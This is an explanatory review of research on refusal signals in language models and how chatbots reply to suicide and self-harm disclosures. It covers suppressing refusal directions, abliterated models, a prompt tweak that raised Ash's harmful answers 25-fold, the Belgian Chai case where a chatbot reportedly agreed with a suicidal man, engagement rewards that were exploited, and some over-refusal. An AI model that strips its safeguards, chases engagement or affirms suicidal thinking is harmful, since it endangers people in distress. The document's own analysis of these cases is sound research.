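Refusal involves more than one direction in a model's activations. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing to help with a crime and declining a question too vague to answer. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet strengthening any of them made the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

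Researchers can also mistake a change of wording for a change of behaviour. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) disabled about 50 neurons, which changed the format of 80 per cent of replies to 520 harmful prompts, but only three replies gave harmful help. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), one intervention on Gemma-2-9B appeared to cut refusals of questions about the model itself from 100 to 35 per cent, according to a phrase count. But an AI judge found that the model had mostly replaced formal refusals with deflections, which would be no improvement for someone who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts.

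### What post-training does to the signal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a refusal direction taken from a base model generally fails to control refusal in that model's post-trained versions.

The training method also seems to affect the refusal signal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from fixed preference pairs as DPO does. In all three models, ordinary SFT and ORPO produced signals more like each other than like the signal from reasoning-based SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the signal built up gradually across the layers after reasoning-based SFT, but peaked in the middle layers after the other two methods.

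The models' behaviour also differed by training method. In Llama, the success rate of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, fell from 65.5 per cent in the base model to 34.3 per cent after SFT, 6.7 per cent after SFT with reasoning and 1.2 per cent after ORPO. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0 per cent to 59.6, 42.8 and 34.4 per cent respectively. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, as well as the data, shapes how a model computes refusal. The comparison with ORPO is weaker evidence for this because the data differed too. ORPO needs paired responses, so it used a separate set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods used 20,000, most of them harmless.

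### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that whether a model classes a message as harmful is partly separate from whether it refuses, so something else in the message could trigger a refusal. They compared the model's internal state at the end of the user's instruction with its state after the formatting marks that follow, just before the answer begins. Instructions grouped by whether they were harmful at the first point, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the second. Harmless instructions that the model wrongly refused were in the harmless group at the first point and the refused group at the second.

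To test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at "No", as if the model's assessment of harm hadn't changed.

A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, reasonably objected that "No" is an answer to the question, so a signal that produces it hasn't produced a refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal" describes what the signal usually does, and that the signal may work superficially by making typical refusal words more likely. They also report that harm signals vary between categories of risk while refusal signals are more uniform. This could explain why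 a refusal signal learned from requests about crimes and other dangers would also respond to a post about suicide.

The harm signal is hard to remove. Zhao and colleagues reported that retraining models to accept harmful instructions barely changed it. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, extended this finding to published models with refusals removed. He fitted a simple detector to the internal activity of 12 small models and measured its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The average was 0.982, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the altered models matched the original assistants to within 0.003. The detector shows that the information is present, but a model may not use it when it writes an answer.

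Models also carry information about self-harm in particular. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained detectors on four small assistants. The best detectors separated self-harm posts from other posts with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 on the SH-Detection dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.82 on X-Sensitive. They missed figurative language and wrongly flagged mental health campaigns and accounts of other people's crises. Some of the signal may therefore reflect vocabulary more than a person's distress.

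*HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that links a model's internal harm and refusal signals more tightly, to make the model harder to trick. This makes sense for harmful requests, but if the harm signal also responds when people disclose self-harm, the tighter link could lead the model to refuse more of them.

### Eight models, real posts and a clinician-written protocol

Goel and colleagues tested how such signals affect models when the message is a real disclosure. They used 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a peer-support forum on Reddit, 1,500 posts from SH-Detection and all 243 self-harm posts in X-Sensitive. Eight models replied to the posts under four conditions: with or without being told that the post concerned suicide or self-harm, and with or without the protocol.

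For the Reddit posts, the information came from a classifier that looked for themes such as loneliness, self-hate and feeling like a burden. For the other two datasets, it was a human annotator's label of self-harm. The protocol sets out three levels of concern. At the highest level, the reply must say plainly that the person may be in crisis, acknowledge their distress, give emergency and 988 contacts, encourage them to reach someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe right now. It must not offer general advice or coping exercises. At the middle level, the model gently asks about suicidal thoughts. At the lowest, it helps with what the person asked and mentions crisis services only if the post warrants it. A model that received the protocol without a label had to choose the level itself.

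OpenAI's GPT-5-nano judged whether each reply refused to engage. Separately, it checked for 29 possible faults, grouped into inattention to danger or distress, stigma, inaccurate information, agreement with harmful beliefs, and overconfidence. A reply with at least one fault counts as flagged, so overlooking a suicide risk and recommending an irrelevant website count the same. The table gives the results for the Reddit posts.

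| Model | Refused, baseline | Flagged, baseline | Flagged, told only | Flagged, protocol only | Flagged, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
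| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

Across the three datasets, Phi-4-mini refused 20.9 to 28.4 per cent of posts at baseline and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5 to 18.9 per cent. Most of the other models hardly ever refused. The judge flagged 13.4 to 45.8 per cent of baseline replies on SH-Detection and 14.8 to 24.3 per cent on X-Sensitive. MedGemma refused fewer than 1 per cent of the Reddit posts and had the most flagged replies, so a low refusal rate didn't make a model safe. Inattention was the most common fault.

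When models were given a label identifying a Reddit post as about suicide, four of the eight did significantly worse and none did significantly better. Llama's refusals fell from 12.9 to 1.2 per cent, but the share of its replies that were flagged rose by 16 percentage points. Models were also instructed not to mention the labels explicitly, which may have discouraged some from naming the danger. On X-Sensitive, Gemma-3-27B became more attentive when given the label, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6 to 63.2 per cent. Across the models, these inaccuracies included irrelevant or untrustworthy sources of support and unwarranted escalation.

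The protocol alone significantly lowered the share of flagged replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the protocol with labels did so in all 24. The two exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and Gemini on X-Sensitive. Gemini's rate of inattention on X-Sensitive rose from 7.8 to 15.2 per cent with the protocol alone, but fell to zero when a label set the level of concern. Without a label, Gemini may have placed many of these short posts at the lowest level, where the protocol discourages raising suicide. The protocol also cut refusals in the models that refused most.

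These are large improvements for a change that needs no training. But the protocol's instructions cover much of what the judge looks for, such as responding to signs of suicide risk, so the scores partly measure how well models follow instructions. Clinicians helped validate the measures, but an AI judge scored the replies, and the study doesn't show whether suicidal people would find them more helpful. Each test consisted of a single post and reply, so this design can't detect failures like OLMo 2's gradual withdrawal over seven turns.

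### Suppressing the signal in two models

Goel and colleagues looked for the refusal signal in the six open-weight models. They compared internal activity on 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing the few that mentioned suicide or self-harm. The resulting signal still predicted which disclosures a model would refuse outright, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama and 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi. The other four models refused too rarely for a thorough test. Under the broader definition of refusal, gpt-oss-20b refused 22 of the Reddit posts and 20 of those in SH-Detection. The signal's AUROC in that model was 0.83 on Reddit but 0.49 on SH-Detection, no better than guessing.

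To test whether the signal causes refusals, the researchers suppressed it in Phi and Llama, the two models that refused most. For each model, they used all the posts it had refused and an equal number that it had answered. The table shows the results for Reddit, based on 646 posts for Phi and 388 for Llama. Because refused posts make up half of each set, the baseline figures differ from those in the previous table.

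| | Phi, unmodified | Phi, signal suppressed | Llama, unmodified | Llama, signal suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused outright | 19.7% | 0.5% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Refused in any form | 35.3% | 18.6% | 34.0% | 0.3% |
| Named the risk | 49.8% | 38.4% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Flagged for risk | 44.7% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 71.9% |

Both models almost stopped giving outright refusals, but nearly three-quarters of their replies now had at least one fault. Phi still avoided engaging in 18.6 per cent of cases, either by sending the person elsewhere or by offering sympathy that could fit any post. Both models also mentioned the risk of suicide less often. Some refusals may have mentioned that risk, so having fewer of them could explain part of the drop.

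Changing the models' activity by the same amount in a random direction left the flagged share close to its original level, at 47.8 per cent for Phi and 46.4 per cent for Llama, so the increase wasn't just the result of disturbing the model. The increase appeared in every combination of model and dataset but one of the six, Llama on X-Sensitive, where the share stayed at 21.7 per cent.

Goel and colleagues tested the average number of faults per reply for significance, but not the flagged share. On the Reddit posts, that average rose from 0.74 to 1.28 in Phi and from 0.88 to 1.23 in Llama. Both increases were significant at the 0.001 level, but without correction for the many comparisons in this part of the study. The researchers also used data about refusals of disclosures to help choose the layer for Phi's main experiment. When they chose a layer using only general instructions, suppression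 had much the same effect.

A reply with more faults doesn't necessarily leave the person worse off than a refusal would. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that a sudden refusal can hurt someone in severe distress, and cites users who called such refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling". None of the 29 faults covers refusal itself, although a refusal can count as inattention if it ignores signs of danger. The experiment shows that the models often replied poorly once they stopped refusing, but it can't show whether a suicidal person would be better off with a poor reply or a refusal.

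The protocol also weakened the refusal signal, so the researchers tested whether this explained its benefits. Weakening Phi's signal by the same amount without the protocol cut refusals of Reddit posts from 35.3 to 15.2 per cent, but raised flagged replies from 44.7 to 57.4 per cent. Restoring the signal while keeping the protocol raised refusals from 1.7 to 10.5 per cent, and only 3.7 per cent of replies were flagged. The protocol's main benefit for Phi therefore came from changing what the model wrote when it did engage. In Llama, random changes reduced refusals about as much as weakening the signal did, and restoring the signal didn't bring refusals back, so the explanation may differ between models.

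An exploratory analysis of 20 inattentive replies from three smaller models suggests which internal patterns accompany poor engagement. In Gemma-2-2B, features for distress and danger occurred alongside hedges and disclaimers. Llama-3.2-1B drew on the style of forum posts and apologies. Qwen2.5-1.5B followed a general template for supportive messages that was only weakly connected to the features for suicide risk. The researchers had to study Qwen's patterns through a related model, and they don't claim that any of the patterns caused the replies.

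### What this suggests about models with refusals removed

Removing refusals from a model may also change its other behaviour, which people who remove them often don't expect. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a model altered this way might turn away fewer people who disclose suicidal thoughts, but also overlook the danger more often. Llorente-Saguer's results make this more worrying, because an altered model can retain the information that a message is harmful without acting on it.

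Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found side effects in two published models whose refusals had been removed. He compared altered versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3 with the originals on 21,600 predictions of whether a share price would rise or fall. The originals never refused this task, yet the altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both altered models also used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own predictions. Stated confidence rose in Qwen but fell slightly in Gemma, so a side effect found in one model may not carry over to another. More optimism and less doubt would be bad in a reply to someone describing a suicide plan, but nobody has shown that the shift extends to such conversations.

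Goel and colleagues temporarily altered two small models in the laboratory, and did not test any of the thousands of published models with refusals removed. Some makers of those models aim a permanent change at the same kind of signal, so the comparison with their models is fairly close. Others retrain a model on new examples, perhaps of role-play or fiction, which could change its tone and knowledge as well as its refusals. An altered model may also come from a parent such as Qwen3.5-9B, which already refused only 0.4 per cent of the Reddit posts. Removing its refusals could hardly make it engage more often, but might still change what it says.

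A direct test would give the same disclosures to published models and to the unaltered models they were made from. Clinicians would rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The test should include the protocol, because Goel and colleagues never combined it with full suppression of the signal. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can add such a protocol to its instructions or just as easily leave it out.

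## Case reports and data from deployed products

Two products whose training is partly public provide evidence from real use. In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on Chai, an app that ran on a fine-tune of the open-weight model GPT-J. Chai's developer had been testing a reward for replies that kept users talking, but nobody has established that the chatbot caused his death or that the reward caused the chatbot's replies. In a 2026 study, Ash, a mental-health chatbot that appears to be built on Alibaba's Qwen3, rarely gave harmful answers about self-harm. Most of the study's authors work for Ash's developer.

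### The death in Belgium

The Belgian newspaper La Libre first reported the case in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). The man was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. Over about two years he had become more anxious about climate change and withdrawn from his family. After his death, his widow found his conversations with a Chai character called Eliza and let the newspaper read them. La Libre reported that the chatbot almost always agreed with his reasoning and seemed to deepen his worries. According to Belga News Agency (2023), he told it about his suicidal thoughts and it did not try to dissuade him.

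His widow said he would still be alive if not for the chatbot, and a psychiatrist who had treated him agreed. But he had been through a difficult period a year earlier, before he used the app. She had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. The Flemish newspaper De Standaard also mentioned a history of psychological difficulties.

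Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, knew of the case weeks before La Libre published it. In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit...* (Verheyden, 2023), he explains why VRT did not run the interview. His team had asked whether the man had earlier psychological problems, had experienced psychosis or was taking medication, and the family's intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive. Verheyden thought a direct link was hard to prove from the small part of the conversations that La Libre had printed.

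| Claim | Who makes it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| He talked with the chatbot for six weeks before he died | His widow and La Libre | Saved conversations, which La Libre read |
| The chatbot did not try to dissuade him | La Libre | The same conversations, mostly unpublished |
| The chatbot encouraged him to act | His widow and several news reports | An allegation, with published excerpts as partial support |
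| The app used a fine-tune of GPT-J | Chai's co-founders | Confirmation from the company |
| He would otherwise have lived | His widow and a psychiatrist | A belief that nobody can test |

La Libre first wrote that the chatbot used ChatGPT technology. Chai's co-founders corrected this in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), saying they had fine-tuned GPT-J, a model by the research group EleutherAI, several times and applied RLHF. One of them added that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai had made the chatbot more emotional, fun and engaging. GPT-J is a base model, so it had no safety tuning for Chai's fine-tuning to remove.

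### A reward for keeping the user talking

Chai described part of its method in a paper published the same month, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. They then trained a small reward model on users' behaviour. A reply counted as good if the user sent further messages, didn't ask for a replacement, or both. In the finished system, the chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

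The researchers compared three such reward models with a chatbot that had none, using separate groups of new users over 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These labels don't measure whether a reply was safe. Suppose someone writes that they can't go on. One reply asks whether they are safe and urges them to ring a friend, so they leave the chat to make the call. Another agrees that nobody understands them, and they keep writing for an hour. Under a reward for continued conversation, the first reply counts as a failure and the second as a success, while a judge following suicide-prevention guidance would rate them the other way round.

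The two kinds of reward can also encourage the same behaviour. Guidance favours inviting a distressed person to keep talking, and an engagement reward might do the same. But the label only records that a conversation stopped, so it is the same whether the user got bored, reached a friend or came to harm.

Choosing among several replies can have a large effect without changing the model's weights. In a hypothetical case where 5 per cent of a model's replies to a despairing message are harmful, about 19 per cent of sets of four replies would include at least one harmful reply. Users would see a harmful reply about 19 per cent of the time if the reward model always ranked harmful replies highest, but only about six times in a million if it always ranked them lowest, because all four replies would have to be harmful. Irvine and colleagues did not measure how their reward affected replies about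 suicide.

It is not known which version of the system the man used. Chai was running tests in which some users had no reward model. The company told Vice that it had used RLHF, but the paper describes choosing among replies as a first step towards reinforcement learning. Users could also create their own characters and write instructions for them, and Vice found several called Eliza.

Other companies have since trained on similar signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for Meta's assistant that predicts which replies users will mark with a "love" reaction. The researchers chose this signal partly because it was the most strongly linked to users coming back. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that one version won 70.7 per cent of comparisons according to the reward model while real engagement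 fell. The developers noticed this reward exploitation because they were measuring engagement, but a developer who measured only engagement could miss a decline in safety.

### What Chai changed

Co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that the company had worked around the clock after hearing of the death, and that the app would now display a helpful text beneath messages on unsafe subjects. Belga reported that the app would direct users who expressed suicidal thoughts to prevention services. When Vice tested the app, it still gave dangerous information about suicide when explicitly asked.

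Chai's *Safety Center* now describes much broader measures. According to the page, the app scans every message for self-harm content and, when it finds any, withholds its reply or substitutes a safer one. People who express an intention to harm themselves also see a notice about crisis services. The app is for adults only and checks users' ages. The page gives no error rates and doesn't explain when the app withholds a reply. If it did so after someone expressed an intention to harm themselves, that person would see the notice but get no answer.

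These safeguards operate outside the model, so they would not protect someone who downloaded one of Chai's published models. They also don't require a different training reward. In a January 2025 Latent Space interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI*, Beauchamp described showing each candidate model to 5,000 users and ranking the models by how engaging or entertaining people found them. He also recalled that the first character to attract regular users, years earlier, was a therapist, so he knew early on that people wanted to use Chai for mental health support, although the company doesn't market it that way.

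In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Chai and three other companion services to explain how they protect children (*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*).

### What incident reports can establish

A single case can prove that a failure is possible, and La Libre's account is good evidence that a chatbot on a popular app could respond to suicidal thoughts without trying to dissuade the person. Journalists at Vice and De Standaard then tested the app themselves and found serious failures. The evidence that the product was unsafe is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused this death.

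This case can't show how often such failures happen. Beauchamp said Chai had 5 million users, but dividing one publicised death by 5 million doesn't give a meaningful rate, because other families may never have found the conversations or spoken to a journalist. News reports also leave out people who felt better after using the app, and some users would have died whether or not they had used it.

The case also cannot show which part of the training led the chatbot to agree with the man. The agreement could have come from GPT-J's pretraining, the novels, the reward model or the character's instructions. It could also have come from the earlier conversation, since a model that continues text tends to stay in an established story. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same conversation to GPT-J, the fine-tuned version and the full system, changing one part at a time. They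 would need the full conversations and the exact version of the system, neither of which is public.

Incident databases can make a case look more certain than it is. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), names GPT-J in its summary but then calls the chatbot ChatGPT-based, and it treats the death as a direct result of the chatbot. Legal cases haven't settled the question of cause either. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review published by an app maker, Moen (2026) found that as of 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

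Most incidents reveal even less about training than the Chai case does. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes that companion platforms rarely disclose their reward structures or safety policies.

### Ash and its underlying model

A company can count the conversations in which its product might have failed, but a journalist usually can't. Slingshot AI, a New York company, did this for Ash, the mental-health chatbot it launched in July 2025. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) combined four published test sets with an audit of 20,000 real conversations.

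Four of the six authors are Slingshot employees, and a fifth, at New York University, received research funding from the company. These ties don't make the results wrong, but outsiders can repeat only part of the work. The test prompts are public, but the conversations and the code for the safety systems are not.

The study describes Ash's foundation model as psychology-focused but doesn't name the model it started from. The best public evidence is *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a page by Slingshot's cloud provider, Nebius. It quotes Slingshot's infrastructure lead on training a "large Qwen3-235B backbone" and adds that Ash switches between models of different sizes during a conversation. *Slingshot AI*, a page by the investor Radical Ventures, instead describes a system trained "from the ground up" on practitioners' expertise. The infrastructure lead's statement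 is more specific, so Ash is probably at least partly a fine-tune of an open-weight model. It hasn't been disclosed whether the study tested that version.

According to Nebius, Ash's reward combines clinicians' comparisons of answers, scores from a general-purpose AI judge, and user signals such as ratings and returning to the app. The clinicians' comparisons count most, so they can outweigh the reward for engagement.

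### Harmful answers and evasive ones

For the main comparison, the researchers used ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Each model answered every prompt 100 times, and an AI judge labelled each answer as potentially harmful or not. They then repeated the test with an added line that gave a harmless-sounding purpose for the request.

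| Model | Harmful answers, original prompts | Harmful answers, purpose added |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 54.0% |

Ash did much better than the others on the original prompts, but adding one line raised its rate 25-fold, to about Gemini's level. The thousand answers per model also cover only ten prompts, so a different ten could change the ranking. On two other test sets, including one with repeated attempts to get around safeguards, every model scored close to 100 per cent.

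The researchers ran all the models without instructions or outside safety systems. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how the Ash and ChatGPT products compare.

Another test measured how often models directly answered 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had rated by risk. Ash answered the four lowest-risk questions directly 5 per cent of the time, while the GPT-5 models always did. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash gave a direct answer in 25 of 100 attempts, compared with 83 for DeepSeek V3 and 84 for Kimi K2. But when the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Ash answered directly in 93 attempts, more than any other model. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low rate of direct answers to low-risk questions could be indiscriminate avoidance. A worried parent looking for basic facts might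 experience it as over-refusal.

### Twenty thousand real conversations

In real use, Ash has two layers of protection. The model can give crisis resources, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and displays a banner when it detects risk. The researchers sampled conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed.

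| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, missed by the classifier | 276 | 68 |
| Of these, confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The September figures include conversations that the judge flagged only once in four readings. The December figures include only conversations it flagged at least three times, because the looser rule had produced more cases than the clinicians could handle.

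Ash's model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed conversations that its classifier had missed. In one conversation, the user had invented a private code for self-harm and levels of danger. The classifier missed a later reference to the code, but the model recognised it and offered help. These results support the case for training the model itself as well as adding a filter.

All three failures involved self-injury. In one, Ash calmed the user without providing a helpline, and the user wrote that the urge had passed. This was scored as a failure, although a cold reply with a phone number would have counted as a success. The researchers themselves warn that looking only for hotline text can be misleading.

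The reported failure rate was 0.38 per cent, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. But clinicians decided that 264 of those 800 contained no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The classifier missed 80 of the confirmed conversations, which therefore depended on the model, and the failure rate among these was 3.75 per cent.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated labels. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that failures probably affect no more than 0.5 per cent of all conversations. That limit is low mainly because few conversations involve risk. In those that do, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54 per cent.

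The audit gives a better idea of how often failures happen than news reports or simulated users can, but it covers only one product, one kind of failure and users who agreed to share their data. It doesn't show what Slingshot's training contributed, because the study didn't test Qwen3 before that training. Running the same public prompts on the unmodified Qwen3 would be a simple first step towards finding out.
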